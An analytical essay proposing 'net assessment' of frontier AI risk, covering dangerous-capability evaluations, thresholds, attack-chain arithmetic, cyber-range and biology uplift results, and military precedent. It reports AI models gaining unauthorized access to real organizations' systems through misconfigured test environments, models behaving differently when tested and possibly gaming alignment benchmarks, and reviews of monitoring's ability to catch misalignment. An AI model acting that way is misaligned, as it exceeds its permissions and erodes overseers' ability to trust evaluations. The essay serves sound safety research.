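# Net Assessment of Frontier AI: Weighing Model Capabilities Against Society's Defenses

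## How AI models are tested for dangerous abilities, and what a net assessment would add

A net assessment of frontier AI compares what attackers could do with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, against what a society could do to prevent the harm, withstand it and recover. The method comes from military analysis, where it means comparing two opposing sides over time to judge which has the advantage, where and why. Companies that build frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, already test them for dangerous abilities before release. These tests support a gross judgment, which covers what a model can do on its own, while a net judgment also counts the defenses that the ability would run into.

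Software patching is a simple example. When a software maker releases a patch for a security flaw, attackers can study it to work out what the flaw was, then attack everyone who has not yet installed the patch. Suppose this takes a skilled attacker 20 days, and an AI model cuts it to two. In a country where organizations install patches within five days, attackers without the model are too late, but attackers with it have a three-day opening. In a country where installation takes 90 days, the model lengthens the opening from 70 days to 88. These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The model would get the same score on any test in both countries, but its effect depends on how quickly each country installs patches. The slower country's government would probably gain more from faster patching than from any restriction on the model, because attackers there already had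 a long opening without it.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. Estimates of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what would exist without it, start from uplift. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Defensive capacity is a society's ability to prevent, detect, withstand and recover from an attack. In the patching example, the uplift is the 18 days the attacker saves, which is the same in both countries. The five or 90 days are one part of defensive capacity.

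### One evaluation, from threat model to release

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they test their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, covers twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds. The dangers that appear most often are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The frameworks began as voluntary documents in 2023, and Anthropic still describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4 took effect in July 2026), as voluntary. But California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

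An evaluation for biological weapons risk begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and what they currently lack. A common threat model is a person with basic scientific training who wants to make a known biological agent but lacks the skill. A test built around this novice reveals little about how much the same model would help an expert. OpenAI uses separate thresholds for the two cases. Its "High" threshold covers helping novices create known threats, while "Critical" covers enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole process without human intervention.

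Next, the testers choose a test. The cheapest is a set of written questions, with experts' answers for comparison. A model can do well on these without being much use to anyone in a laboratory, since knowing a procedure doesn't mean being able to carry it out. In an agent task, the model gets tools, such as a web browser and a place to run code, and must complete a job with many steps. In expert red teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help out of the model, then judge how useful that help would have been. The most expensive test, often called an uplift trial, randomly assigns novices to work with the model or with ordinary tools and compares how far each group gets. Developers usually combine several of these tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, tested how far the model could automate some of the preparatory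 work, and used a public set of biology questions.

Testers also have to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. Attackers may find ways around a model's refusals, so testing it with those refusals in place could understate the danger. As Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes, developers normally run cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards that ship with released models. Testing this way carries its own risk. In four of Anthropic's evaluations, a misconfigured test environment had a live internet connection, and the models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems.

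Scores from human trials are often hard to interpret. Suppose 20 novices attempt a task with the model and 20 attempt it without, and five succeed in the first group and two in the second. The uplift is 15 percentage points, or a success rate two and a half times as high, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. A larger trial would settle the matter, but it would take more time and money, and by then the developer may have a newer model.

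Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold takes judgment. OpenAI's biological threshold, for example, requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, and someone has to decide whether 15 points is meaningful. Microsoft deliberately prefers qualitative thresholds, to stay flexible while the science is young, whereas xAI and Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks. Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on how far a model could stand in for the company's own staff. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document about the model's testing published at release, Anthropic concluded that the model was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". The evidence for such a judgment was thin in an earlier risk report, from February 2026. Most of the tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top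 for the tests to distinguish between them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion about capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

If the model crosses the threshold, the developer adds safeguards. These include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, and tighter security around the model's weights, the files needed to run a copy. Finally, the developer decides whether and how to release the model. In 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it.

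Anthropic has also loosened the link between thresholds and decisions. Version 3.0 of its policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less weight on a yes-or-no finding about each threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of one of the company's system cards. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that the new version drops its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary flexibility. These descriptions could both be accurate, because an overall assessment can include evidence that a threshold leaves out, such as evidence about the world's defenses, but also makes it easier for a company to reach the conclusion it wants.

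### Where outside defenses enter the decision

Nearly all the defenses in these frameworks are the developer's own, such as its classifiers, its security, and its control over who gets access. The frameworks that METR collected in December 2025 vary in how much they allow for factors outside the developer, such as whether a DNA supplier screens its orders or how quickly hospitals would notice an outbreak.

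| Company and level | What crosses the threshold in biology | Point of comparison | Room for outside defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known threat | Tools available in 2021 | None in the wording |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale | A world without generative AI | Implicit in "expected harm" |
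| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could end in catastrophe | What the same people could do otherwise | Implicit in whether the scenario ends in catastrophe |
| Microsoft, "High" | Meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled actor with a known threat, or to an expert with a new one | Publicly available information | None in the wording |

OpenAI's fixed baseline is practical because the company can measure every new model against the same standard. But the threshold would not change even if a country introduced strict screening of DNA orders or abolished it.

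Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a net judgment because it refers to expected harm, which is the probability of each outcome multiplied by the damage it would do, added up over the outcomes. Screening lowers the probability that an attempt succeeds, and vaccines and hospital beds lower the damage if it does. Anyone who applies the threshold therefore has to make assumptions about these defenses, even if unstated, and the threshold doesn't specify which ones to make. Two careful analysts could agree on a model's uplift and still disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold because one had more faith in public health.

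The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to define tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, and allows them to add "risk estimates" and other suitable measures. Signatories could therefore consider the state of outside defenses, but that provision does not require them to.

Outside defenses have most visibly influenced the last step of the process, deciding who gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the large increase in its capabilities, and supplied it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. This plan makes sense only if defenders with early access can find and repair flaws before attackers get a comparable tool, so it depends on a rough net assessment of both sides. A full assessment would estimate quantities such as how many flaws the partners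 can repair in a month, how many users then install the repairs, and how long it will be before someone else releases an equally capable model.

Researchers already treat testing AI systems and studying their effects on society as separate work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international statement, has separate sections on "system evaluations" and "downstream impact assessment". An industry of benchmarks and outside testers now supports system evaluations, but downstream impact assessment has no comparable routine, and no developer holds a release until one is done.

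### What the tests assume

These tests are reassuring only if two inferences hold. The first is that a model showing no dangerous ability in testing lacks that ability. The second is that warning signs will appear early enough for people to act before the danger arrives.

Tests can miss an ability that a model has if testers make too few attempts. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt. Testers who try it 100 times have a 37 percent chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one. This is a bigger problem in computer security, where attempts are quick and a program can check the result, than in a laboratory, where each attempt may take weeks.

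Testing can also fail because the tests are too easy. A test sets an upper bound on a model's ability only if the model fails some of it in an informative way. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but could not get one without building harder tasks. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate, fully and reliably, frontier research projects that take several weeks, but that conclusion also relied on past trends and a small amount of evidence from Anthropic. As models outgrow the tests, outside evaluators depend more on the company they are evaluating. For the successor model, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and a staff interview. METR supplemented this with a small amount of its own testing during ten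 business days of access. Anthropic could review and edit the resulting text before METR approved it.

A third way to fail concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Models sometimes behave differently when the situation looks like a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Reviewing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this might weaken the evidence that the model was well behaved. Training may add to the problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies report good results on benchmarks of alignment (whether a model's behavior fits its developers' intentions), but that it is hard to know whether training has simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. Cotra, who takes part in METR's investigations but writes in a personal capacity, also says there are no settled methods for measuring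 whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control.

The inference about warning signs depends on timing. Suppose a model's ability rises by one point a month, testers measure it every three months, and new safeguards take four months to build. The developer's models could gain seven points between the last reassuring test and the day the safeguards are ready, so the warning line must be at least seven points below the dangerous level. If progress doubles in speed, that distance must double too, and a line that was prudent last year is now too close. This calculation assumes steady growth, but Anthropic lists among the limitations of its August 2026 risk report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

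People also have to recognize the warning when it comes. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR later examined the models Anthropic had as of July 15, 2026, with access to a private version of the company's report and other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold in July. If experts are still debating whether a model crossed the threshold four months later, a good part of the time the warning was meant to provide has already passed.

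Safeguards can also lapse without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, notes an eleven-month gap in the coverage of one of Anthropic's classifiers. After discovering the gap, the company revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons upward, though still to no higher than "low". Nobody could have found the gap from the model's test scores, because the tests measured the model rather than the safeguards around it.

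### METR's October 2026 review

The same problem is at the center of a dispute over misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues in eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. The first claim is about ability, and says the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm without being detected. Several are about inclination, such as the claim that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others are about protection, where Anthropic is more cautious. It rates successful mitigation of severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had found as only "somewhat likely".

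Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. But their reasoning differed from Anthropic's, relying mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

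It may seem ungrateful to quarrel with the reasons for a conclusion one accepts. The reasons matter because they determine how long the conclusion will last. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it must be able to, it must be inclined to, and the safeguards must fail to stop it. In symbols,

P(harm) = P(able) × P(inclined, if able) × P(not stopped, if able and inclined).

With invented figures of 2 percent, 10 percent and 50 percent, the product is 0.1 percent. If the next model is much more capable, so that the first figure rises to 80 percent while the others stay the same, the product is 4 percent, forty times as high. A skeptical reviewer who does not accept the evidence for the other two figures has to allow that they could be close to 100 percent. That reviewer's upper limit on the risk rises from 2 percent to 80 percent in a single model generation. The true increase could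 be larger than the formula gives, because a more capable model may also be better at evading the monitors.

If the argument had rested on safeguards, Anthropic could have applied its conclusion to the next model after checking that the safeguards still worked. A conclusion based on limited capability can't be reused this way, because developers are working to make models more capable. The successors were released before the review was published. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. By then it had raised its own rating of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

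METR had also held its position before. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, it agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of what those models could not do. A year and several model generations later, the case for low risk still rested mainly on limited capability. The evidence about the models' inclinations and the protections around them was not yet strong enough to replace it.

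The October review warrants some caution. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had far more access for its November work on AI research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors. Readers therefore cannot check most of what the evaluators saw. Cotra argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the investigators as well as the company.

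This part of the risk report is already a small net assessment, because the reviewers asked whether the company's monitoring and containment would stop a model that misbehaved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) applied similar questions to AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Such an assessment is feasible inside a company because one organization holds the records for both the model and the protections, but the evidence about protection was still much weaker than the evidence about capability. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, laboratories, hospitals, software makers and governments provide most of the protection, and no developer has their records.

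### The case for narrow tests

Developers can reasonably reply that narrow tests are inexpensive, repeatable and give results early. A company can run a question set on every version of a model during training. It can also give this year's model and last year's the same tasks to see the trend. This kind of comparison let METR call Mythos 5 a roughly on-trend advance even without an upper bound. The company gets the results before release, while it can still hold the model back, whereas the effects on society appear later and may be irreversible by then.

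A company is also responsible for its model but has no control over how fast a hospital installs patches. If thresholds depended on the state of the world's defenses, a developer might have to withdraw a model because a government had cut its public health budget. More worryingly, a developer in a hurry could nearly always cite some defense to justify tolerating a dangerous ability, which is harder to do when the threshold refers only to the model.

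The tests have also changed what companies do. In the exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei explains that Anthropic put very strong biological safeguards on its models because of concerning results in uplift trials, and he counts this among the decisions that cost the company commercially. Anthropic didn't need a model of the public health system to make that decision.

The reply is a convincing argument for running the tests but a weaker one for stopping there, because a gross judgment can also be too cautious, and the score doesn't measure the harm that results. The safeguards that keep Fable 5 away from high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity apply to everyone who uses it. A security team at a small hospital that isn't a trusted partner may lose help it needed to repair its own systems. Whether the block makes the hospital safer depends on how many attackers it stops, how many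 of them can use another model instead, and how much it slows the repairs. Testing the model can measure at most part of one of these quantities.

A net assessment would start from the test results and add the measurements they leave out. It would be slower and less certain than the tests, and repeating it for every version of every model would be impractical. It makes more sense to redo it when a test shows a jump in ability or when defenses change, such as through a new screening law or the loss of a monitoring program. It would also have to account for how abilities combine, since developers mostly test them one at a time, while a real attacker would need several to work together.

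## How separate abilities combine into a complete attack

Most attacks that could do severe harm take several steps, and an attacker who fails at any one of them fails altogether. Analysts call this series of steps an attack chain. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, divide a cyberattack into seven steps, from scouting the target, through getting in and setting up a means of control, to achieving the attacker's goal. They looked for tests of AI models at each step and found very few for the middle ones. An evaluator who relies on separate tests therefore has scores for some steps, almost none for others, and no measurement of the whole attack.

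### The arithmetic of a chain

The simplest model assumes that every step must succeed and that success at one step doesn't change the odds at the next. The chance of completing the attack is then the product of the chances at each step:

P(attack succeeds) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 0.3 chance at each. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.3 to the fifth power, which is 0.00243, or about one in 400. A model that doubles the chance at one step, to 0.6, doubles the total to 0.00486. A model that doubles all five multiplies the total by 32, to 0.078, or about one in 13. Evaluators who tested each skill alone would report five modest gains, each from 0.3 to 0.6, none of which would look like an emergency.

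Separate scores can also exaggerate the danger. Suppose a model makes four of the steps certain to succeed but leaves the fifth with a success rate of 0.01. The attacker still fails 99 times in 100. Skeptics raise this bottleneck objection to worrying test results most often in biology, where they expect laboratory work to stay difficult whatever a model can explain. The objection is mathematically sound, but the protection could disappear quickly. If the next model raises the last step from 0.01 to 0.5, the attacker's chance jumps from 1 percent to 50 percent. More generally, improving a step whose success rate is p can multiply the attacker's overall chance of success by at most 1/p. Improving a step that already works nine times in ten therefore adds little, so an evaluator who can run only one test should usually test the weakest step.

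Defenders benefit from the same multiplication, because halving the chance of success at any one step halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds. These probabilities depend on the defenses as well as the attacker. For example, the chance of getting a dangerous order past a DNA supplier depends on the attacker's skill and on how carefully the supplier screens its orders.

### Retries, shared skill and outside help

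Real attackers can often repeat a failed step. If the attacker in the first example can try each step up to ten times without penalty, the chance of passing each step rises to 97 percent, and the chance of completing all five rises to 87 percent. If every failure instead sends the attacker back to the first step, ten attempts at the chain give only about a 2.4 percent chance of completing it. With unlimited tries at each step and no risk of detection, the same attacker would eventually succeed every time. But if one failure in five alerts a defender who ends the attack, the chance of passing each step falls to 68 percent, and the chance of completing the chain falls to 15 percent.

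An attacker who succeeds at one step may also be more likely to succeed at the others. If one attacker in five succeeds 90 percent of the time at every step and the rest only 15 percent, the average at each step is still 30 percent. But about 12 percent of all five-step attacks succeed, nearly fifty times the result of multiplying the averages. Dependence between steps can also hurt the attacker, as when a clumsy first step alerts the defenders and makes every later step harder.

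An attacker may be able to get past a blocked step another way. Someone who can't make a component may be able to buy it, and an intruder who can't break into one system may find another that offers the same access. If two independent routes each have a 0.3 chance of success, the chance of passing the step rises to 0.51. An accomplice can also supply a missing skill. If the attacker has a 0.01 chance of passing a step and an accomplice has a 0.9 chance, handing over that step makes the whole attack 90 times as likely to succeed, without any change in the model. A bottleneck that shows up in tests of lone novices might therefore not exist for a small group with one trained member.

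Apart from detection, these complications mostly make the true figure higher than the simple product. Researchers can measure the difference more easily for cyberattacks than for biological attacks.

### Complete attacks on simulated networks

Tests of single cyber skills are usually capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve hidden text. Scores on Cybench, a common set of these exercises, rose from 10 percent in early 2024 to 82 percent in November 2025, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, a report by Irregular, a company that tests models for such skills.

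A cyber range, by contrast, is a simulated network in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built one called "The Last Ones". Taking over its network completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports both kinds of result for an early version of that model. The model succeeded on 73 percent of expert-level single tasks but completed the range in only 3 of 10 attempts, getting through 22 of the 32 steps on average.

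If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30 percent completion rate would require a success rate of about 96.3 percent at each step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the model completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, which would require 98.4 percent. Under these assumptions, a gain of about two percentage points per step doubles the number of completed attacks, and most skill tests would be too coarse to detect a gain that small. With only ten attempts, chance alone could produce the difference between three and six completions. But the later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. By then, AISI's longest single tasks had nearly saturated.

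The steps aren't equally hard. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. It trailed the leading closed models by about four months on single tasks and by nearly seven on the range. AISI could not tell whether a model that stalls like this lacks the skill for one step or the ability to sustain a long operation.

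Average progress can also hide an occasional complete attack. NIST, the US standards agency, ran a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, on the same range. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker could keep trying until one attempt succeeds, and attempts can be cheap. AISI put the cost of a full-length run with GLM-5.2 at about $46. But repeated attempts work only if nobody notices the failures, which is a reasonable assumption in a range without defenders and much less so in a company that watches its network.

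Irregular tested single skills and complete operations side by side. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation it carried out with OpenAI, compares that model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: simulated network attack | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
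| Complete multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Multiplying the three single-skill scores gives 41 percent for the older model and 52 percent for the newer one, an increase of about a quarter, while success on complete scenarios more than doubled. The comparison is rough because the three skills are not the steps of any scenario, but it suggests that GPT-6 Astra improved at something the single tasks hardly measure. The most likely candidates are planning and recovery from failed steps, which the scenarios require but short exercises mostly don't.

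On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on its hardest range so far, a simulated company that does sensitive research. Earlier ranges contained planted weaknesses that led to the goal. This one has stronger protections and no planted route, so the models had to find their own. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

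Performance on single tasks improves gradually, but on a long chain of steps that can be retried without penalty, one model can fail every attempt and its successor succeed every time. This is because a model will nearly always fail until it can eventually get past every step, after which it will nearly always finish.

The conditions favored the attacker, however. AISI switched off the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. AISI had also disabled one of Windows' built-in defenses because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Evading detection was the skill that barely improved in Irregular's tests, and a range without a security team does little to test it. A model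 that can complete Zero Energy might do considerably worse against people who are watching for intrusions.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the hardest group of challenges in Irregular's test of real software and hardware. The two tests pose different problems, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with AISI's. A challenge with one well-protected product leaves few ways around it, whereas a network has many connected systems, and AISI observed the models combining what they learned from several of them. If so, hardening individual products protects a network less than tests of those products suggest.

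The obvious next experiment is to add defenders to the range. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a design that runs the same attacking agents on the same network with and without AI defenders, and compares several defensive strategies, from guarding a single chokepoint to protecting each machine. The difference in the attackers' success measures how much the defense helps. With enough runs, it could give a net assessment figures that capture-the-flag scores and undefended ranges don't provide.

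### Novices in the laboratory

Nobody can run a complete biological attack as a test, so researchers measure knowledge, planning and harmless laboratory work instead. Models do very well on the first two. By 2025 the best models beat specialists with doctorates by up to 60 percent on open-ended biology questions, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). Models also help beginners, at least on written tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models outscored novices with only the internet, and even experts, on questions relevant to biosecurity. In AISI's own study, non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure.

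Active Site, a research organization in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether AI models help people do hands-on laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to one of two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off. Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks stood in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. They could try each task as many times as they liked.

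Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group, which had no models. The models did seem to help with growing cells, where 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. That difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The model group also succeeded about six days sooner.

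This gain disappeared in the later steps. Of the 53 people who learned to grow cells with a model's help, four (8 percent) went on to complete the core tasks, compared with five (12 percent) of the 42 who learned without one. At those rates, only about one in ten participants would have finished even if the models had taught all of them to grow cells. Assembling DNA was one of the main obstacles, because participants had to choose the right fragments and reagents and the models frequently suggested wrong ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because much of the work is easier to show than to describe.

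The trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Across three independent tasks, a 1.4-fold gain on each would compound to a nearly threefold gain, but their estimate for the core sequence as a whole was only 1.3. Both figures are very uncertain, but there is no sign in them that small gains were multiplying as the simple model predicts.

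The trial supports only limited conclusions in either direction. A real attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one continuous process, none of which the trial required. But participants had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help, and used models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, so a model that adds little for a novice might add more for someone with training. They caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

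The trial partly supports the bottleneck objection, which is older than today's models. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* quotes predictions from 2003 and 2008 that home laboratories would soon let almost anyone create new organisms, and it counts the resulting fear of amateur bioterrorists among the field's myths. The trial's low completion rates fit that view, since knowing more about biology did not get many people to the end. But more than half of the internet group taught themselves to grow cells, a step skeptics would have expected to be harder because it depends on sterile technique and a practiced eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Part of the difficulty in assembling DNA was choosing the right sequences, an information problem of the kind better software can solve. An assessor who accepts the objection should therefore say which step is the bottleneck and why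 it will last, then test that step again with each new generation of models.

Removing the laboratory bottleneck would still not raise the risk of an outbreak in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial would go along with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgment, and forecasters had expected 27 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Still, a smaller rise in risk than in skill makes sense if some outbreaks have other causes and would-be attackers face obstacles outside the laboratory.

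### Tools, specialist software and neighboring fields

Every test result applies to a model with a particular set of tools and budget. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use other programs, divide up a task and keep track of its work. AISI found that in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised average success on a set of software engineering tasks by almost 40 percent compared with the strongest models using only a basic scaffold, though the gap appeared to narrow later. Budget can make a similar difference. On one of AISI's longest cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 became fully reliable only after the testers removed the limit on how much text it could process.

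Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that evaluators should treat the model, its scaffold, its tools and its degree of autonomy as one system, because testing models in isolation understates the risk. Booz Allen is a consultancy with a commercial interest in cyber defense, so its wider call for the United States to seek "cyber overmatch" deserves some skepticism, but AISI's results support its conclusion about testing. Those results also complicate a developer's decision about release, because a model that falls safely below a capability threshold in June may exceed it in September, with the same weights, if somebody writes a better scaffold.

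People can also use several models together, and such combinations can sometimes accomplish what none of the models would do alone.

In biology, general-purpose models increasingly work alongside specialist software that analyzes and designs biological sequences. Using this software once required training, but a general model can now operate some of it from plain-English instructions. AISI tested this with plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use in genetic engineering. With web search and biology software, models could find the sequences they needed from high-level instructions, but as of 2025 they struggled to complete a design from start to finish, for example by joining the pieces in the wrong order. So even in purely digital work, the models had the separate skills before they could combine them. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make significantly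 fewer errors in sequence analysis, an area where the models in their trial performed poorly for participants. Nobody in that trial used such a system, so it provides little evidence of what a novice could do with a general model and specialist software together.

Some attacks require abilities from two fields at once. Modern laboratories rely on networked equipment and shared data, so a weakness in their computer security can become a biological hazard. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a systematic review, lists reasons why few people look for such problems. Laboratories underreport incidents, hold few exercises to find weaknesses, and tend to assume that ordinary IT support will deal with any threat. Many life scientists are only partly aware of the threats. Developers' safety frameworks typically set separate thresholds for biology and cybersecurity. A model could stay below both thresholds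 and still help with an attack that requires moderate ability in both fields. An evaluator would find this only by testing the two abilities together.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which draws on workshops with more than 300 participants, treats the risk to society as the product of three factors. These are threat (what hostile actors want and can do), vulnerability (the weaknesses that let them succeed) and consequence (the resulting harm). A capability test measures only part of the threat. AI may increase all three factors, for instance by helping attackers, making systems more complex and harder to oversee, and leaving less time to respond. If each factor rose by half, the risk would more than triple. The formula has the same weaknesses as the chain model. In addition, nobody measures vulnerability on a scale that would give "rose by half" an exact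 meaning.

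## How military net assessment works

Military analysts in the 1960s had a similar problem. They could count the tanks, ships and missiles on each side, but they had no accepted way to judge from the counts who would win. In *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, Marshall (1966) explained why better counting would not solve this. Andrew Marshall was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked on defense, and he later ran the Pentagon office that made net assessment a regular practice. He argued that a country has military power only in relation to a particular opponent. Saying that American forces were stronger in 1966 than in 1960 meant little, because the forces they might have to fight had grown too.

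### Why counting forces is not enough

Analysts usually estimated power with a table of each country's troops, weapons and budgets. Such a table is a static count, which adds up each side's assets but doesn't show how they would use them against each other. Marshall called this an "evasion of the problem". The table leaves out where the fighting would happen, what bases each side has nearby and whether supplies could get there. It also leads readers to assume that equal forces mean equal power.

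Marshall's counterexample was Germany's rapid defeat of France and Britain in 1940. Skypek (2010) adds in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* that the Allies had the larger force overall but a smaller one in the sector where the Germans broke through. Skypek also cites evidence that the larger side has won most wars, but analysts cannot identify the exceptions in advance by counting forces.

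It may not even be possible to rank countries by power. Marshall pointed out that if A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, it isn't clear that A is stronger than C. An island with a good navy might blockade a trading nation whose army could overrun a landlocked neighbor, but the island's navy would be useless against that neighbor.

Marshall preferred measures that accounted for distance and supply. In one study, analysts drew lines on a map of Asia showing how far away the United States and China could each support a given number of military units. The two countries' lines met well inside the continent, even in difficult areas such as India's northern border. Many people had assumed that China would have the advantage there, and comparing the number of divisions on each side would not have shown that they were wrong.

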